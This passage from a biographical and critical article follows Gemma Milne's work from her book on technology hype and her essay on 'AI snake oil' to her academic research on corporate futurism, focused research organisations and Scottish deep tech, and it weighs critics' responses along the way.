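Chemistry World called the book well researched and thought-provoking, and praised Milne's understanding of how inventions get from laboratories to companies. Its reviewer particularly liked the chapter on batteries, which follows the supply chain and weighs the climate against human rights, geopolitics and economics. Milne told Bowman that demand for phones, laptops and electric cars puts great pressure on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines the cobalt for their batteries, but that the people who buy these devices and cars don't feel it.

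The Spectator Australia's reviewer also thought the book was strongest on ethics, but was not convinced that hype holds back progress and wanted to know who was responsible. For instance, Milne wrote that people often present cancer sequencing without mentioning its flaws, but she did not name or quote anyone who did. The criticism is a little too sweeping, since the book discusses D-Wave and Musk, but it matches Clegg's complaint about the missing press offices.

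University College London's Department of Science and Technology Studies chose *Smoke and Mirrors* as its common reading for 2021–22. Each summer the department asks all its staff and students to read the same book, which it then uses in induction week and first-year courses. The tutor in charge picks from titles that staff and students suggest, according to WeAreSTS. Milne was a doctoral student there by then, so the choice was not entirely independent. In May 2022 she discussed the book at the department with Jack Stilgoe, a professor who studies the governance of new technologies (WeAreSTS, *Gemma Milne on Smoke and Mirrors in conversation with Jack Stilgoe*).

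### From readers to insiders

In 2020 Milne put most of her hope in readers. "My solution to hype is that everybody thinks their way around it," she told FUTURES Podcast. She had considered something like advertising regulation but thought it would be hard to apply, since hype is sometimes just loud, or true but out of context. She admitted that her solution was idealistic and that someone should probably test it. She told Walter that people who knew about the problem and still didn't engage critically were complicit in it.

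Milne's chapter "Uses (and abuses) of hype" appeared in Kaltheuner's *Fake AI* (2021), a collection of essays about AI products that don't do what their sellers claim. She argued that hype creates value "regardless of the substance behind it". It brings in money, good employees and social standing, which help an idea through the long and expensive process of getting from laboratory to market, but it does the same for a worthless product. She concluded that AI snake oil is an inevitable by-product of hype, and that anyone who profits from hype about AI helps to create the conditions for it.

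In the same book, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who popularised the term "AI snake oil", explains how this can happen. He uses the term for products that nobody has shown to work and that scientists have strong reasons to think cannot work, such as software that judges job applicants by how they talk in a video. He told Kaltheuner that because "AI" is such a loose term, companies can use real progress elsewhere to sell these products. An honest laboratory that oversells a real advance in image recognition can therefore help companies sell the hiring software.

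Milne still wanted audiences to think critically, but she now wrote that this was "not enough" to limit hype. She said builders, investors, researchers, policymakers and commentators, herself included, had to face their own part in it, possibly with "a pinch of low-level shame". She also thought hype had no place in serious discussions about regulating technology, and she wanted to change the conditions that reward it, including insecure work in journalism, competition for funding and the pressure on academics to publish.

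This is a better diagnosis than the one in 2020, because a careful reader can ignore an inflated claim but can't stop a company from making the next one. It also partly answers the reviewers who asked who was responsible, though Milne named professions, not companies. Her remedy is still vague. She asked for "more boring AI" and more cautious pitches, but a founder who pitched cautiously would still compete with others who didn't. She wrote that "publish or perish" should die, but didn't say who could end it or how universities would then decide whom to promote.

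## Academic research on hype, corporate futurism and deep tech

By August 2023 Milne had moved from UCL to the University of Edinburgh, where she was in the final year of a PhD in sociology. That month she joined the University of Glasgow as a research fellow in "digital society and economy", where part of her job was helping other social scientists apply for grants. Milne told her new colleagues that she had three projects under way. The first was on corporate futurism, the business of helping companies think about the future. The second covered "New Space", the commercial space sector, and how the creative industries shape its political imagination. The third grew out of her journalism and was on the political economy of deep tech, meaning how money, ownership, institutions and power determine which technologies get made and who benefits.

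Milne was still a doctoral researcher in March 2024. By May 2026 the University of Glasgow was referring to her as Dr Milne, and she was a lecturer at its Adam Smith Business School. Her thesis does not appear to be public and is not among the 13 publications the university lists for her. She now teaches a course on new venture creation, and had earlier interviewed several critics of start-ups on Radical Science.

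Much of what she published in 2024 and 2025 was applied work with colleagues on digital technology in outdoor environmental education, fairness in the move to sustainable energy, and lifelong learning in Scotland's financial sector. With Phoebe Moore and three others, she also wrote *Data on our Minds* (2024), a working paper for the Institute for the Future of Work on the workplace use of affective computing, technology intended to read people's emotions.

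### Selling the future to companies

Milne summarised her research on futurists in a talk at Goldsmiths, University of London, in March 2024. According to PERC's abstract, *Making a Market for the Metamodern* (2024), some companies pay consulting firms for scenario planning, in which managers work through several possible futures. Others turn to academics who study the future quantitatively, and some hire science fiction writers. The companies hope to stay relevant, beat their competitors and get through a "perma-crisis".

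Futurists give clients reasons to keep buying. They argue that companies that think better about the future will be more ethical as well as more profitable, which makes future-thinking seem necessary and sometimes righteous. Ideas about risk and uncertainty also keep changing, so futurists can adapt their services to each new worry.

But the clients have to make a profit, and some futurists felt misunderstood. They spoke of having to smuggle the "real" futurism into businesses like a Trojan horse, in the language of managers and finance. Milne calls this tension "productive" in her subtitle, probably because a futurist can offer both virtue and profit, and can recommend more futurism to a client who wants only the profit. The word "metamodern" in the title fits these futurists quite well, since cultural theorists use it for a mood that swings between sincere hope and ironic doubt.

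Milne had seen similar demand at Ogilvy Labs, where some clients wanted to look innovative without changing much. Buyers of futurism also have trouble checking what they bought, since a company that commissions a scenario for 2045 will not know for two decades whether it was right. Futurists could answer that a scenario can be useful without coming true, for example by showing managers that their plan depends on cheap energy. That is a fair defence, and describing how futurists win clients cannot refute it. Testing whether the advice works would require comparing companies that bought it with similar companies that did not.

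In June 2025 Milne presented a paper in Stockholm, *Fixing the 'Fix', Or: Why My Feelings About Corporate Futurism Matter!* The title suggests that she had begun to treat her own reactions as part of the evidence. Sociologists who spend time with the people they study often do this, and Milne had more reason than most because she had done similar work at Ogilvy. That experience would help her notice things an outsider would miss, but it could also lead her to judge futurists too harshly or too leniently.

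### Critical hype studies

While Milne was finishing her doctorate, other researchers were organising a field around hype, the subject of her book. In 2024 Vassilis Galanos of the University of Stirling and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya convened a panel at a large science and technology studies (STS) conference. They wanted to write a paper on hype with as many interested people as possible, according to Human-IST's *Multi-Author paper out* (2026). The group that formed there held a conference in Barcelona from 10 to 12 September 2025. More than 400 people registered, and the programme had 80 presentations as well as workshops, artworks and short films. STS scholars met journalists, psychologists and designers to discuss subjects from quantum technology to K-pop fans, according to Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025).

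Milne gave the opening keynote at the Hype Studies Conference, "Hype and the Age of Badness". Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's announcement, *Hype Studies Conference (CNSC)* (2025), introduced her as a journalist and author. It said she would discuss hype as a defining force of the age, which can shape what people collectively imagine and help to justify political and economic agendas, but can also produce distortions, crises and mistrust. This claim is much larger than the one in *Smoke and Mirrors*, where the typical victim of hype is a reader who takes a slogan literally. The organisers may have written the description themselves, and they had good reason to make the keynote sound important. Milne has also given a talk with a milder title, "Living well with hype", which appears in Bakken & Bæck's *Talks on hype*.

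The group released its 21-author paper, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, in February 2026. Milne is listed fourteenth, but the names after the two organisers are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) define the field as a collective, multidisciplinary effort to understand the social, technical, emotional, economic and political workings of hype. They argue that hype is "a structuring condition intertwined with funding, legitimacy, and power", and not only exaggeration or distortion.

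In their view, hype mobilises people and money, and it is also "performative", meaning that talking about a future helps to bring it about. Hype can also lead funders and the public to stop considering alternatives when one vision of the future gets most of the attention. They draw on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about technology affect what people do now, and on narratology, the study of stories. Their methods range from ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods with a group, to computer analysis and art. They want more research, more public involvement and teaching materials for "hype literacy".

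The broader definition captures harms that a check for exaggeration would miss, such as when a true claim about fusion energy draws money away from something better. But it also makes hype harder to identify. Milne's older idea of hype as exaggerated publicity at least lets a reader compare the publicity with the facts. If hype is a condition of the whole system, it is less clear what a technology without hype would look like, or how researchers could tell hype from ordinary optimism.

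The claim that hype narrows the choice of futures is also hard to prove, because projects that were never funded leave few records. Rejected grant applications would be a good source of evidence. Galanos and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties, including a "hype paradox" and the field's uncertain boundaries. They also call hype "a central force", a claim that researchers who want to establish a new field have an obvious interest in making.

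### Focused research organisations

Milne's recent work is less about promises and more about who pays for research, who owns the results and what kind of organisation does the work. Some of it still concerns language. Her chapter in *The Need to Rename Tech* (2026), "Servants of Capitalism*: Angel Investors", gives a new name to wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. The new name serves much the same purpose as her rewritten headline about robots. Another 2026 chapter, with Mathias Møllebæk, examines the role of "digital" in pharmaceutical markets.

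Her main study of organisations is *Taking Root: Focused Research Organisations in the UK* (2026). A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit that works on one research problem suited to neither a university laboratory nor a start-up. Sam Rodriques proposed the idea as a graduate student. In 2019 he emailed a chapter of his thesis to the chief innovation officer of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, who recalls this in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*.

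The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* argued for FROs in Britain, citing UK Biobank as a charity that runs like a start-up. In a summary of the briefing, the Tony Blair Institute describes an FRO as having 10 to 30 employees under full-time technical founders. An FRO works towards measurable milestones for five to seven years, then passes on what it has built to start-ups or longer-lived non-profits.

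Milne led the project behind *Taking Root*, with Mary Wang and Jillian Gordon, from January to July 2026. It had £25,000 from the Innovation and Research Caucus, which does research for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. The research question, according to the Caucus's *Projects*, was whether and how focused research organisations (FROs) could make the British research system more resilient. The team followed the first British group of FROs from Convergent, the American non-profit that has launched most FROs. The researchers planned to use interviews and documents and to work closely with Convergent's British arm, according to the University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025). They were particularly interested in whether UKRI would have to change its rules on who can apply for funding.

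Convergent ran a residency in which founders developed their proposals and then presented them to a panel of funders. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations* expected one or two to launch in early 2026, and two did so in April. Both got their money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) describes them:

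- Echo Labs, with £7 million, measures ecosystems on a large scale and uses machine learning to forecast how they will change.
- Meridial, with £14 million, is building a microscope system to track the connections between brain cells in living animals over time.

Meridial shows why someone might want an FRO. Researchers can already map brain connections in detail, but mostly in removed tissue, which shows them at only one moment. Tracking the connections in a living animal takes years of engineering that seldom earns an academic many publications, and the main customers would be other scientists.

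Working with Convergent gave Milne's team access to these organisations as they formed, which would have been hard to get otherwise. It also meant working with a partner that stood to gain from the rule changes the team was considering. Because the project ended about three months after the launch, the team could study how founders set up an FRO but not whether one meets its milestones, which won't be known until at least the early 2030s.

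In August, sixteen organisations, including Convergent Research and the Royal Academy of Engineering, challenged the rules in an open letter accusing UKRI of "a de facto ban on supporting new organisations". UKRI asks newer bodies for three years of audited accounts and for research income or spending that averages £500,000 a year, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026). The signatories wanted UKRI to accept alternative evidence, namely substantial backing from a funder it already trusts. UKRI replied that it had to give taxpayers assurance and value for money, but was considering what more it could do.

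The three-year rule is a bad fit for FROs. One that lasts five years would spend more than half its life waiting to qualify, however much ARIA had given it. UKRI's caution still makes sense for organisations without such a backer, since a new body can fail and lose public money. The letter's proposal deals with much of this risk, although it relies partly on the judgement of other funders, who may have backed the organisation for their own reasons.

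FROs also have competition from the "Lovelace" laboratories that the Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to set up. These would free ambitious scientists and engineers from short grants and judge them on whether they build up a field rather than on what they publish. They would suit research whose goal is still uncertain, whereas an FRO has to state its milestones in advance. The former Schmidt Futures officer supports both, and they could coexist, though they would probably compete for some of the same money.

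Another problem for Milne, who wants alternatives to the start-up, is that an FRO may end by passing its work to a venture-backed company, which delays the usual model more than it replaces it. What happens to the open data and tools will depend on who maintains them after the staff leave.

Milne also co-wrote a 2026 paper on ideology and entrepreneurship with Dominic Chalmers, Felix Honecker and David Johnson. It covers accelerationism, the belief that society should speed up technological and economic change, and degrowth, the view that rich societies should deliberately produce and consume less. Naudé (2024), in *Entrepreneurship Is Dangerously Obsessed with Growth*, tentatively concludes that degrowth, as its supporters currently imagine it, leaves no room for entrepreneurs. FROs are a partial counterexample, because their founders take risks and build organisations without trying to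 grow them forever. However, FROs depend on grants, which are funded by money earned elsewhere.

### Deep tech in Scotland

Milne co-directs the Deep Tech Innovation Centre, which Glasgow set up to study why Scottish deep-tech companies struggle to grow and whether other kinds of funding, ownership and governance would help. In May 2026 she, Honecker, Chalmers and Gordon published a report on the Scottish sector with the data company Dealroom. They combined investment data with the views of people in the sector to establish where it works, where it doesn't and what should change.

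Dealroom's *Scottish Deep Tech Report 2026* values Scotland's venture-backed deep-tech start-ups at a combined $7.9 billion. It reports that deep tech receives 57% of the venture capital invested in Scotland, against a European average of 32%, and that among comparable economies only Switzerland has a higher share. More than 80 university spinouts, companies that commercialise academic research, contribute over half of the sector's value. AI companies have raised $216 million since 2020.

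But there are more than 200 companies at the two earlier stages of growth and only five scale-ups. People in the sector said that companies tend to reach 20 to 30 employees and then stall or are acquired, usually by a foreign buyer. They thought Scotland had plenty of scientists and engineers but few people who could take a product from the laboratory to a large market.

The 57% is less encouraging than it sounds because it is only deep tech's share of investment. That share could be high even if total investment is small, or because investors find little else to back. Investment per person is a better measure of whether the companies have enough money, and according to the report, it still trails that of the world's leaders.

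University of Glasgow's *Helping Scotland to achieve its deep tech potential* (2026) sets out five recommendations:

- Train commercial and operational leaders as well as founders, partly through postgraduate and executive courses.
- Teach investors, public buyers, suppliers and regulators enough about deep tech to work with these companies.
- Change the prices, design and management of shared facilities, which companies know about but often find unsuitable.
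- Use public purchasing to give Scottish companies their first customer before they follow investors abroad.
- Support long-term social science research into how deep tech works in Scotland.

The advice on facilities is the most useful because it corrects a likely mistake. A government that sees empty laboratories might pay for a directory or an advertising campaign, but the companies already know where the laboratories are and need different terms for using them. Public purchasing could also help, since a first customer gives a company income and evidence that its product works, but it could leave a hospital or council with an unproven product bought mainly because the supplier was Scottish. Buyers could usefully ask Milne's own question, "depending on what?"

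Two of the recommendations would create more work for business schools and social scientists. That is awkward in a report by business-school academics, particularly as one of them has studied how futurists create demand for their own services. But people in the sector reported the shortage of commercial leaders, and it is hard to think who besides business schools would run the courses.

Milne said Scotland should learn from other places without copying them, and be "as imaginative about the institutions that steward deep tech as about the science". The evidence for a specifically Scottish answer is mixed. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK top European deep tech hub and startup champion* finds a similar pattern across Britain, with strong start-ups and weak late-stage investment. If companies stop growing mainly because nobody will invest the next £50 million, better managers will help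 only a little, and the remedy may lie with pension funds and investors outside Scotland. The shortages of managers and money can also reinforce each other, since investors avoid companies without experienced managers, who in turn avoid companies without money.

Milne leads "Owning the Future?", a £120,000 study of intellectual property in deep tech that runs from October 2026 to March 2027. She is also a co-investigator on a £1.4 million network on responsible and resilient materials for electronics, which is due to last until April 2029. She has led a smaller study of supply chains for quantum technology, and her interest in supply chains dates back to the battery chapter of *Smoke and Mirrors*. Four new doctoral students were due to join her in October 2026, one of them to study alternative ways of financing deep-tech companies with a social purpose.
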